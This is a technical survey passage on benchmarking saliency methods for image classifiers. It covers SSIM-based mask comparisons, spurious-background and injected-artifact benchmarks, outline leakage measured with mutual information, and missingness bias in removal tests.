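### The strict mask and the relaxed mask

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 saliency methods with two reference masks. The first, GT-1, is 1 on every background pixel and 0 on the animal. This is strict because it treats the whole background as equally important. A network might recognise bamboo from a few stalks, and a map that marked only those stalks would be correct but look very different from the mask.

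The second mask, GT-2, allows for uneven importance. To make it, they removed the animal, applied the saliency method E to the empty background b, and multiplied the resulting map by the strict first mask m. The relaxed mask, m ⊙ E(b), is still zero on the animal, but elsewhere it equals the method's own map of the background.

They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to predict how similar two images look to people. It compares small patches at the same position in both images and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for two patches A and B:

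SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance and σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches. The first factor compares the patches' brightness and the second compares their patterns, and identical patches score 1. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero and are usually set to 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

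The table gives the average scores over 190 images for nine of the methods. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP.

| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
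| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Across all 15 methods, scores range from 0.78 to 0.98 on the relaxed mask and from 0.063 to 0.70 on the strict one. Adebayo and colleagues take the relaxed scores as evidence that the maps identify the spurious background, and say the strict scores give similar evidence. But VarGrad has the best relaxed score and the second-worst strict score.

### Why the masks disagree

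Adebayo and colleagues computed SmoothGrad-Squared by squaring the finished SmoothGrad map. Squaring doesn't change which pixels have the largest absolute values, but the strict score falls from 0.63 to 0.063.

The SSIM formula explains how this can happen. The strict mask is uniformly 1 on the background, so a map scores well there if it is bright and even. A map with the value 0.3 throughout a patch of background has an SSIM of 0.55 with the mask. Squaring the map lowers the value to 0.09 and the SSIM to 0.18. Speckle also lowers the SSIM. If the values in the patch average 0.3 but have a standard deviation of 0.1, the SSIM is only about 0.05. The strict score therefore depends heavily on a map's contrast and smoothness, which have little to do with whether it marks the right region.

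The relaxed mask has the opposite weakness, because it favours dark maps. Two unrelated patches, each with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, have an SSIM of 0.82, because the constant C₂ outweighs the tiny variances. Squared maps and variance maps tend to consist of a few bright points on a nearly black background. That would explain VarGrad's scores on both masks, since a nearly black map resembles another nearly black map more than a white mask.

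Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of Fashion MNIST images from a network trained on that dataset with maps of the same images from a network trained on ImageNet photographs. VarGrad's maps from the two networks looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.87, but their pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03.

### Consistency with the method's own map

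A more basic problem with the relaxed mask is that the reference for each method is partly made from that method's own output. The score is SSIM(E(x), m ⊙ E(b)), where x is the image with the animal. On the background, this compares the method's maps of the same scenery with and without the animal. A method can therefore score well there with a wrong map, as long as adding the animal doesn't change it.

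Even an edge detector, which uses no model, would match its own reference perfectly in the background away from the animal. The pixels of x and b are identical there, so their edges are too. A method that marked the wrong bamboo stalks would also score perfectly there if it marked the same stalks in both images.

Only the animal's region, where the mask is zero, tests the claim that a correct map leaves the animal blank, and this region may contribute little to the average SSIM. Suppose the animal covers 17% of the image, and a map matches the reference perfectly on the background but marks the animal brightly. The SSIM is about 1 on the background and about 0 on the animal, so the average is about 0.83. The gradient and SmoothGrad both scored 0.83. Their maps may instead have been better on the animal and worse on the background, but the average doesn't show which.

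For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues report that random Gaussian noise has an SSIM of only 0.000003 with the maps. Noise is a very weak baseline for judging the 0.78. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose patches have given averages and no negative covariance with the other map, the expected SSIM is lowest for those with zero covariance. Strong noise is therefore close to the worst case for the index. Two unrelated patches with a standard deviation of 0.3 and equal averages have an SSIM of 0.005, compared with 0.82 for the two dark patches above.

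Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could reveal wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the map of an image from a network that had learned its wrong label with the map from a network that had learned the right one. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, and they concluded that saliency maps might be ineffective for finding mislabelled images because the maps were too similar. Almost the same range of scores counted as success in the background test, where high similarity was the desired result. Maps can therefore score about 0.8 without any agreement that would confirm they are correct.

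*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) uses a much stricter standard. It treats two maps as similar enough only if their SSIM is 0.99 or above, a threshold based on earlier work that related SSIM to the similarity people perceive. No method reached that threshold on either mask. It would also overturn much of the conclusion about wrong labels, because most of the scores behind it would then count as a visible difference. In NeurIPS's public reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), one reviewer called measures such as SSIM ad hoc, and another asked what could be concluded when maps looked similar but ranked the pixels differently.

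### Do the methods diagnose the fault?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested can diagnose a spurious background. They print maps for four of the images, two of dogs and two of birds, and these maps clearly mark the background. The printed maps and the scores support a narrower claim, that this network's maps don't leave the background blank and change little in that area when the animal is removed.

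A saliency method can help diagnose a faulty model only if its maps for that model differ from its maps for a sound one. If a method marked the bamboo just as strongly for a network that recognised dogs by their faces, a developer would learn nothing from seeing it marked. Adebayo and colleagues had trained a sound network on the unaltered photographs, so they could have run both networks on the same composite images and compared how much of each map's total score fell on the background. Instead, their table of scores compares the methods with noise. BAM had already compared models in this way, but for an object rather than a background.

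In another part of the study, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the randomisation test on a VGG-16 network. The maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when the upper layers were random. On the birds and dogs, these methods scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on the relaxed mask, about the same as the gradient and Integrated Gradients. If these methods are insensitive to what the upper layers have learned, the background test failed to detect it.

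That conclusion is open to dispute. Binder and colleagues point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no set of upper layers can make it affect the output, and a correct map will leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In their own test, which blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the network's output, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The background scores can't settle the dispute, since methods on both sides of it did equally well.

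### Would people reject the model?

A map that correctly marks the background helps only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning. Each participant played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers and had to judge whether a model was ready for customers.

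The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network to recognise ten breeds of dog. To create the spurious model, they gave each breed its own background in the training images. Beagles appeared in a canyon, pugs on a highway and Great Pyrenees in snow. The test images had the same backgrounds. The other models were a normal one, one with a randomised last layer and one trained on random labels. The researchers also applied the normal model to breeds it had never seen.

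Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's prediction and a saliency map for each. They rated whether the model was ready on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") and gave a reason. The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Normal model, median | Normal model, mean | Spurious model, median | Spurious model, mean |
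|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, participants rated the spurious model much lower than the normal one, but the ratings varied widely and some people still recommended it. They rejected it less firmly than other faulty models, such as the one trained on random labels, which had median ratings of 1 or 2. With Integrated Gradients, the spurious model received a slightly higher mean rating than the normal one. Integrated Gradients also has the highest strict score on the birds and dogs, so a good score against the mask did not lead to good decisions, although the two experiments used different networks.

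Most participants who saw the spurious model said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but they weren't sure that this was a reason to reject the model. The other faulty models were easier to reject because their predictions were visibly wrong. For those models, participants relied mainly on the predicted labels and seldom mentioned the maps. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that people could choose only one reason, and that a wrong label is a more obvious choice than a strange map, even for someone who used both. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may rely less on labels in a field they know less well than dogs.

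The study also can't show how much the maps contributed to the spurious model's lower rating, because every participant saw maps and no group judged the same photographs and labels without them. A beagle in a canyon or a pug on a highway may have looked suspicious even without a map. The paper's statistical tests compare the three saliency methods within each model and find a clear difference among them for the spurious model (p < 0.0001), but they don't compare the spurious model with the normal one. A later paper with the same lead author, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), concludes that such maps are useful only for visible signals that the user already knows to look for.

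### Aeroplanes on the coast and cats in the bedroom

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reused the design to check a new way of evaluating saliency methods, called trend tests. These tests measure whether the maps change along with a gradual change in the model or the image. For example, as the network's errors level off during training, the set of highest-scored pixels should also stabilize.

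He and colleagues created a model with a known fault by training a ResNet-18 network to distinguish aeroplanes placed on a coast from cats placed in a bedroom, using 1,000 images of each. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, they also tested the model on objects alone and on images with the backgrounds swapped.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aeroplanes on the coast, cats in the bedroom | 96.65% |
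| Cats on the coast, aeroplanes in the bedroom | 64.55% |
| Objects alone | 58.45% |
| Backgrounds alone | 90.10% |

They concluded that the background mattered more than the object and used the background as the ground truth region. They acknowledged that the model might use both, but expected the highest-scored 10% of pixels to lie mainly on the background.

The object also affected how the network classified the swapped images. He and colleagues list the images in the order of the labels, which implies that a cat on the coast counted as correct if the network classified it by the coast. If so, the network followed the background in about 65% of the swapped images and the object in the other 35%. If it had ignored the objects, it should have followed the background about 90% of the time, as it did when there was no object. A correct saliency map would therefore have to mark the object in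 many of these images.

He and colleagues report the SSIM between the background mask and the maps from two methods. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared, which combines Integrated Gradients with squared and averaged maps of noisy images, scored 0.81, and plain Integrated Gradients scored 0.25. In their example, the first method marked only the sky, while the second marked both the sky and the aeroplane. They consider the first more faithful, and their trend tests ranked the two methods in the same order. But with only two methods, two rankings will agree half the time by chance. The network used both the object and the background, so the map that marked both may have been the better one.

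The order is also the reverse of what the bird and dog results would suggest. In that study, Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 on the strict mask and SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.063. The two studies used different networks and different squared methods, but scaling the maps differently before the comparison could reverse the order by itself, because SSIM with a uniform mask depends strongly on brightness.

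## 2021: what the outline of a cropped object gives away

BAM and the birds-and-dogs experiment can show that a saliency map is wrong only if their claims about what the network uses are true. Zhou and colleagues disputed those claims in 2021. They argued that a network may ignore a feature that seems obvious to the experimenter, and that Yang and Kim had checked their models on images unlike the training data. They also pointed out that when a dog is removed from a picture, the outline of the hole still shows that it was a dog.

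### When either clue is enough

People who inject a feature usually pick one that is easy for a person to see, but a network may rely on another. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found that networks tend to rely on textures. A network they tested, trained on Adebayo and colleagues' images of birds and dogs, was highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. In their view, this invalidates the claim that a correct map marks only the background. They don't report the accuracies, so it is unclear whether the animals or the backgrounds were the stronger clue.

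To see what this result implies, suppose a network adds up evidence for "dog". Bamboo counts +3 and a dog +2, sky counts −3 and a bird −2, and the network answers "dog" if the total is positive. It classifies all three kinds of test image correctly. In a training image of a dog, the dog supplies two of the five points, so a correct map has to mark it.

Even a picture of a dog in the sky might not reveal this. Its total is −3 + 2 = −1, so the network outputs "bird", just as it would if it ignored animals. The score is more informative, because replacing the dog with a bird lowers the score by four points, to −5, but leaves the output unchanged.

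A correct map may still leave the animal unmarked. A network that used only the stronger clue in each image would also pass all three tests, but in a picture of a dog in bamboo, the dog would have no effect on its score. Zhou and colleagues' result removes the justification for a mask that is zero on the animal, but it doesn't show how much importance the animal should get.

They make a similar objection to the BAM models trained with dogs in only some of the scenes, since a network can recognise a bamboo forest by the bamboo. But accuracy drops without the dog, which is some evidence in Yang and Kim's favour because it shows that the model relied on the dog in some images.

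### Test images unlike the training images

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, the revised version of the BAM paper, Yang and Kim (2019) tested their models on scenes without objects and on objects against plain grey. Zhou and colleagues object that a low score on such images is ambiguous, because the network may not be using what is left of the image, or it may be behaving erratically because it was not trained on images like that.

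This objection applies only to failures. A network can misclassify strange images for many reasons, but with ten classes, the object model couldn't have classified 93% of the objects on grey correctly by accident. That score remains good evidence that it didn't need the scenes. Objects and scenes were paired evenly, which is enough to explain the scores near 10%.

The same reasoning supports Zhou and colleagues' own check, because their network succeeded on animals without backgrounds, which are also unlike the training images. However, neither check shows what the network recognised about the object. An animal or a backpack on a plain background has a clear outline, so a network that used only silhouettes might also do well.

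### A hole in the shape of a dog

Zhou and colleagues' third objection concerns the ground truth region. The background around a cropped dog ends exactly where the dog begins, so it shows the dog's shape. A network could therefore recognise dogs by their contour and still yield the map Adebayo and colleagues wanted, which marks the background and leaves the dog blank. The map would then be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the dog didn't matter.

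Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much the surroundings reveal. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Let O be the class of the object, S the scene, and m the mask, meaning the set of pixels that the object covers. Suppose the experimenter picks the scene without regard to the object or its outline, so that S is independent of both O and m. Someone who sees only the pixels outside the mask, each in its place, learns the mask and the visible part of the scene, S_out. What they learn about the object is

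I(O; m, S_out) = I(O; m) + I(O; S_out | m) = I(O; m).

The middle expression splits the information into what the mask reveals and what the scenery adds once the mask is known. The scenery adds nothing because it is independent of the object. The surroundings therefore carry I(O; m) bits about the object, even though none of its pixels are visible.

For example, suppose two classes are equally common and the outline alone always lets an ideal observer name the class with 90% confidence. Before seeing the outline, the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The outline has therefore removed about 0.53 bits, more than half of the original uncertainty.

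The outlines could also carry more information at the same accuracy. If 80% of them were unmistakable and the other 20% useless, the observer would still be right 90% of the time, but the outlines would carry 0.8 bits on average.

The general condition in Zhou and colleagues' critique is feature independence, which means the pixels outside the ground truth region contain no information about the injected feature. If those pixels don't reveal the label in any other way either, a network that beats chance must be using something inside the region.

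In a composite, the dog fills the hole, so the contour appears in the image as a contrast between neighbouring pixels. A simple edge filter subtracts a bamboo pixel from the dog pixel next to it. Its gradient is 1 with respect to the dog pixel and −1 with respect to the bamboo pixel, so a correct gradient map gives both the same absolute score. Half of the contour's importance then lies outside a mask that follows the dog's outline exactly.

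### Tight boxes, fixed boxes and random blobs

An experimenter can reduce the leakage by counting a larger area as the object's region. The table continues the example with two classes. The 70% for the tight box is invented.

| Region | What its shape reveals | Correct guesses | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | the silhouette | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Tight box around the object | height and width | 70% | 0.12 bits |
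| Fixed box, the same for every image | nothing | 50% | 0 bits |
| Random blob, drawn before choosing the object | nothing | 50% | 0 bits |

A tight box reveals no more than the outline, because the outline determines the box. But the box still gives information about an object's class if one class is usually taller or wider than the other. Yang and Kim scaled the objects, which makes size less informative but doesn't change their proportions.

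A box of fixed size reveals nothing about the object inside if it is large enough for every object. The experimenter can also move the box at random, as long as its position doesn't depend on the class. The random blob works only if the experimenter draws it first and then shrinks the object to fit inside. If the experimenter instead draws a blob around each object, bigger objects get bigger blobs, so the blob again reveals the object's size.

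A fixed box also contains the object's edge and some of the scenery beyond it, but this makes the test less precise. If the box covers 40% of the image, a map with random scores puts about 40% of its total inside the box, and a map that spills over the dog's edge isn't penalized. Zhou and colleagues accepted a similar loss of precision in the benchmark they built in response, which scores every pixel that any of its injections could have changed.

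### Where this affects the two benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues note that BAM uses a similar cropping procedure. Yang and Kim did make the images this way, but the cropping affects only some of their tests. When they removed an object, they put back the original photograph of the scene, so those test images contain no hole and outline leakage can't explain any result on them.

The outline also doesn't help the scene model predict the scene, because objects and scenes are evenly paired. The input dependence rate uses only this model, so the critique does not apply to that metric.

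The object model can use the contour, and this could distort the model contrast score. Yang and Kim averaged the importance of the pixels inside the traced outline. If a correct map marks a band along both sides of the edge, this average leaves out the outer half, and the object looks less important than it is. The error is probably modest, since marks outside the outline don't lower the average. The measure that Li and colleagues later proposed is more vulnerable, because it uses the share of a map's total importance that lies on the object. For a model that used only contours, a correct map might reach a share of only 50%.

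The even pairing does not hold for the models trained with dogs in only some of the scenes. If dogs appear only in bamboo forests, a dog's outline identifies the scene. A scene model could learn to use that outline, and a correct saliency map would then highlight a thin strip of bamboo around the dog, which BAM would not count as part of the dog.

In the birds-and-dogs images, the scenery alone is enough to determine the class, so the outline adds no information about it. But the outline does give the network another way to identify the class. A network that recognises bamboo and one that recognises dog contours could both produce a map that is blank on the dog and bright around it.

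The two maps may differ. A network that uses contours should depend mostly on pixels near the object's edge, while one that recognises bamboo may use stalks anywhere in the picture. But Adebayo and colleagues averaged the similarity between map and mask over the whole image, and a narrow band along the object's edge contributes little to that average.

The test on empty backgrounds is better evidence, because those images had neither an animal nor a hole. The network did well on them, so it didn't need contours, although it may have used them when they were present. An experimenter could test this by pasting plain grey dog-shaped and bird-shaped patches into the sky. If the dog-shaped patches raised the score for "dog" more than the bird-shaped ones did, the network would be responding to the shape, since the scenery and colour would be the same.

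### How much backgrounds and outlines reveal

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how well networks can classify photographs from their backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect, fish and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. A random guess is right 11% of the time.

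They made three versions without the object. In two, they removed the whole rectangular box around the object and either left it black or filled it with copies of a strip of background. In the third, they blacked out only the object, tracing its outline with the GrabCut algorithm. ResNet-50 networks trained on these versions, which contained only backgrounds, correctly classified between 42% and 49% of the ordinary test photographs.

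This shows that features are not independent in ordinary photographs, even without any outline, because fish tend to be near water and vehicles on roads. Pairing objects and scenes at random, as BAM does, removes this source of information but not the outline.

An appendix to the paper lets us compare outlines with boxes. The table shows the accuracy of five ResNet-50 networks on backgrounds with a black hole in the shape of either the object's outline or a box.

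| Training images | Object-shaped hole | Box-shaped hole |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds with an object-shaped hole | 70.9% | 36.8% |
| Backgrounds with a box-shaped hole | 37.9% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary photographs | 42.2% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary photographs, about four times as many | 55.8% | 34.0% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 26.7% | 15.3% |

A network trained and tested on images with object-shaped holes was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a network trained and tested on images with box-shaped holes. The outline may not account for all of the 17-point difference. A box also removes the background between the object and the box's corners, and GrabCut can leave parts of the object in the picture. Xiao and colleagues removed bad cut-outs by hand only from the test set.

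The last row is better evidence about shape, because this network was trained on objects in front of random backgrounds, where associating scenery with classes would not have helped. It still classified 26.7% of the images with object-shaped holes correctly, about 16 points above chance, but was only 4 points above chance with box-shaped holes. Its training images had no black holes, so the outlines probably contain more information than it used. Leftover parts of the objects could have helped it, though.

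Xiao and colleagues conclude that more training data may help networks learn to use shape, but their text and table don't quite agree. For the larger set of ordinary photographs, they report in the text that outlines have an advantage of about 13 points over boxes, while the difference in the table is 22. For the smaller set, they call the two results similar, but outlines are 9 points ahead in the table.

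They also looked at whether the size of a box gives away the class. A network trained on objects against black reached about 23% accuracy on images with only a background, which they attribute to the size of the box where the object had been. But its accuracy was almost the same whether the box was black (23.6%) or covered with background (22.6%), although the covered box is harder to see. Another possible explanation is that the network learned from some of the original scenery left around the cut-out objects.

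These results don't transfer directly to a saliency benchmark. The silhouettes of a fish, a violin and a car differ more than those of ten breeds of dog, so outlines may reveal less when the classes have similar shapes. Xiao and colleagues also didn't score any saliency methods. They show maps for two images. As expected, the maps for the network trained on random backgrounds highlight more of the object than those for the network trained on ordinary photographs, but two examples only illustrate this difference.

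### Seams around pasted objects

Pasting leaves traces besides the outline. Xiao and colleagues mention rough edges and remnants of the old background, which affect a network's accuracy whatever the new background shows. To control for this, they made two sets of composites, one with backgrounds from other images of the object's own class and one with backgrounds from a random class. Both sets have the same kinds of traces, so a difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of the background's class.

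The network trained on ordinary photographs classified 86.0% of the unaltered test images correctly, 73.8% of the composites with a background of the same class, and 53.6% of those with a random one. About 12 points of the 32-point drop can't be attributed to misleading backgrounds, because they also appear in the control, where the new background came from the right class. The seams may account for some of those 12 points, and the loss of the object's own surroundings for others.

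In most BAM images, the seam around the pasted object doesn't help a network tell the classes apart, because every image has one. But when only the bamboo forests contain pasted dogs, a network could identify the forest by detecting the seam, without recognising the dog. A correct saliency map for that network would mark the seam and leave the dog's face blank.

The birds and dogs both have seams, but the seams could differ by class because the outlines come from two separate collections. If the outlines in one collection were looser, a rim of the original background could reveal whether the animal was a bird or a dog. Testing this possibility would require comparing the edges of the two sets of cut-outs.

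### Holes in removal tests

Tests that remove the highest-scored pixels have the same problem, except that the saliency map determines the shape of the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes it with mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the image after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

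The left side is all the information about the class in the altered image, which a retrained network can exploit. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels themselves, which is all the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third, which the paper calls the mitigator, is the part of the mask's information that the altered image doesn't contain.

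If the experimenter fills the hole with a single colour, the mask is usually easy to see. The mitigator is then zero, and all of the mask's information counts. In the earlier example of two animals on uninformative scenery, suppose that a saliency map marks exactly the animal's pixels. Once these are removed, the remaining pixels contribute nothing, but the outline still contributes 0.53 bits. A retrained network could reach 90% accuracy, and the test would wrongly indicate that the map had missed the important pixels. A fill that hid the hole completely would raise the mitigator to 0.53 bits and correctly reduce the total to zero.

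The paper shows that the mask's shape alone can strongly change a method's score, and finds significant leakage for popular saliency methods on real data. A map that traces the animal precisely leaves a more revealing hole than a coarse blob does, so the more precise map can score worse.

The same paper introduced ROAD, which fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours, so that the hole is harder to see. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a ROAD test on ImageNet to its usual removal tests because the shape and pattern of removed pixels can leak information. Its new method has the best overall ROAD score on all three classifiers tested.

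If the tester injected the feature, it is simpler to restore the original pixels. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses images that exist in a clean and an altered version, and replaces each pixel that a map marks as important with the pixel from the clean version. The two versions are identical outside the injected feature, so this leaves no hole, and the paper describes any remaining leakage as negligible.

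### Networks that misread the holes

A hole can also mislead a network that was never trained on images with holes, an effect that *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls missingness bias. Convolutional networks gave the wrong class whichever small part of an image the researchers blanked out, and they seemed to respond more to the pattern of the blanks than to the rest of the picture. In an example that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reproduces, a ResNet-50's predictions include crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling.

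Missingness bias and outline leakage often have opposite effects on accuracy. Leakage keeps accuracy high after the object is removed, while missingness bias lowers it even if the object is still there. A removal test measures only their combined effect, so it can't show how large each one is.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) demonstrate the bias in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16 × 16 pixel squares and removed more and more of the squares, either at random or in order of importance according to a published set of saliency maps. The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 over the whole process, as an area under the curve.

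| How they removed the squares | Random order | Most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Filled with black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Filled with grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Removing the most important squares first should do the most damage, but when the removed squares were filled with black or grey, removing squares in a random order did more. A removal test would therefore have rated random scores above the published maps. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the important squares tend to lie together. When they removed irregular segments instead, removing the most important ones first did the most damage with every kind of fill.

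Their own remedy is layer masking. At each layer, the network processes only the visible part of the image and a narrow rim that continues the colours or activations at the edge, then passes an updated mask to the next layer. This way, it never processes a large black area with a sharp border. With this method, the squares rated most important mattered more than random ones.

The fill also affects saliency methods that themselves hide parts of the image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that the fill made LIME's maps inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi computed LIME maps for 512 images with each kind of masking, then covered the 20 highest-scored segments with grey. With one way of dividing the images into segments, accuracy fell to 57.0% for maps made with black filling, 34.8% for grey and 22.9% for layer masking. A poor benchmark score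 for LIME may thus be due to the fill colour rather than to LIME's linear model.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, are less sensitive to blanks. They can also skip the missing patches, which avoids the artificial colour and border, but the positions of the remaining patches still show where the gap is. An existing network has not been trained to use that information, but a network retrained on such images could learn to use the shape of the gap.

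### Measuring the effect of shape directly

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tried to isolate the effect of the outline. They took photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and covered the object with a mask that followed its shape. For comparison, they cut each mask into four 112 × 112 pixel quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers just as many pixels but no longer looks like the object.

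Moving the quarters also uncovers parts of the object, so the difference between the two conditions doesn't measure shape alone. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore compared this difference across kinds of masking. If a network uses the outline of a black or grey mask, it should do better with object-shaped masks in those colours than with layer masking, which is meant to hide the outline. They found that, on average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy when the mask had the object's shape and the highest when the mask was in pieces.

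The effect was especially large for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes. Colour may have contributed, as Balasubramanian and Feizi point out, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. A black patch shaped like sunglasses looks much like sunglasses. For some other classes, the fill caused errors. For example, the network often mistook a prairie grouse covered by a black patch for a black grouse. An average over all classes combines these errors with the leakage, so it doesn't give the size of either.

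Training a ResNet-50 on images with grey patches made it much more robust to missing areas in general, but didn't solve the problem. For sunglasses and megaliths, the network still seemed to use the shape of the mask.

This experiment demonstrates outline leakage in a trained network, but it covers objects in ordinary photographs and gives little indication of how much a saliency benchmark's scores would change. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure that change for BAM or for the birds and dogs. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as black shapes on white, would be an easy way to estimate the information in the outlines. For the birds and dogs, an accuracy of 90% would mean that the outlines carry at least 0.53 bits. Finding out whether the benchmark's own network uses that information would take a further test, such as the one with grey patches in the sky.

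## 2021: forcing the model to use the injected feature

In the earlier benchmarks, a network could ignore the injected feature and still classify most images correctly. Zhou and colleagues designed a benchmark that rules this out. They changed the labels of photographs at random, so that the original content no longer predicted them, then added an artifact, such as a watermark, that predicted the new labels. A network that classifies these images accurately must be using the artifact. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2022.

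The running example is a network that detects cancer in X-rays. The X-rays come from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the cancer centre prints a timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. Its images also show cancer more often, so the network may learn to rely on the timestamp. Developers who suspected this could compare the network's output for the same X-ray with and without the timestamp. They need a saliency method only for artifacts that nobody has thought of.

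### Making the original image uninformative

The procedure starts with label reassignment. With two classes, the experimenter keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the classes are "cancer" and "healthy". A network that diagnosed every X-ray perfectly would match the new label in 80% of cases. It couldn't do better, because nothing in the X-ray shows whether the experimenter flipped its label. If r were 0.2, the best strategy would be to answer the opposite of the diagnosis, which would again be right 80% of the time. Without the artifact, the expected accuracy is therefore at most

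p* = max(r, 1 − r).

The cap is lowest at r = 0.5, where each label is equally likely to be either class, so even a perfect diagnosis matches the label only half the time.

For more than two classes, a table R gives the probability that an image of class i receives the new label j, and Zhou and colleagues use the largest entry as the cap. This cap is never below the best possible accuracy, but it can be far above it. Suppose that one of three equally common classes always keeps its label, while images of the other two receive any of the three labels with equal probability. The largest entry is 1, so the cap is 100%, but the best possible accuracy is (1 + ⅓ + ⅓)/3, or 56%. All of their experiments have two classes.

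The experimenter then adds the artifact according to the new label, for example by placing a watermark on every image now labelled "cancer" and on no others. A network can reach 100% accuracy by looking for the watermark, and any expected accuracy above p* must come from the watermark. At r = 0.8, an accuracy of 95% shows that the network uses the watermark for some images, though it may use the X-ray as well. At r = 0.5, the X-ray can't raise the accuracy at all, so any accuracy above 50% comes from the watermark.

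### The chance of passing by luck

The cap applies to expected accuracy, and a network could exceed it by luck on a small test set. For N test images, the probability that a network without access to the artifact reaches an accuracy of p or more is at most

Σ C(N, n) · p*ⁿ · (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = pN (rounded down) to N.

Zhou and colleagues tested each network on 200 images. At r = 0.5, a network that guessed would have an even chance of being right on each image, and 95% accuracy would require at least 190 correct guesses. About 2.4 × 10¹⁶ of the 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) possible outcomes meet that threshold, so the probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Luck is not a realistic explanation, even if a researcher trains hundreds of networks.

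The guarantee gets weaker as r approaches the accuracy of the network. At r = 0.9, a network that recognised every original class and ignored the artifact would have a 0.8% chance of getting at least 190 of 200 images right. At r = 1, the experimenter flips no labels and the cap is 100%, so even perfect accuracy cannot prove that the network uses the artifact.

### A missing watermark is also evidence

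Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom edge. A network could learn to check only the top edge and answer "negative" when it finds nothing there. For a negative image, a correct saliency map would then highlight the empty top edge, not the watermark at the bottom. A benchmark that scores maps on whether they mark the visible watermark would count this as an error. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks often have this flaw, because they use only the injection region that belongs to the image's own class.

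Their solution is the joint effective region. If φₗ(x) is the set of pixels that injection l would change in image x, the joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the possible injections:

φ∪(x) = ∪ₗ φₗ(x).

In the example, the relevant region contains both edges in every image. When only the positive class has a watermark, the region is the area that the watermark covers, even in images without one. A correct map for an image without a watermark might highlight a patch of ordinary sky in the corner, which a person judging by eye would probably take for an error.

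The region also has to allow for randomness in the artifact. In the experiments, the watermark appears at a random position within a fixed rectangle. A network has to check the whole rectangle to rule out a watermark, so the region includes all of it.

### Why a fixed region prevents outline leakage

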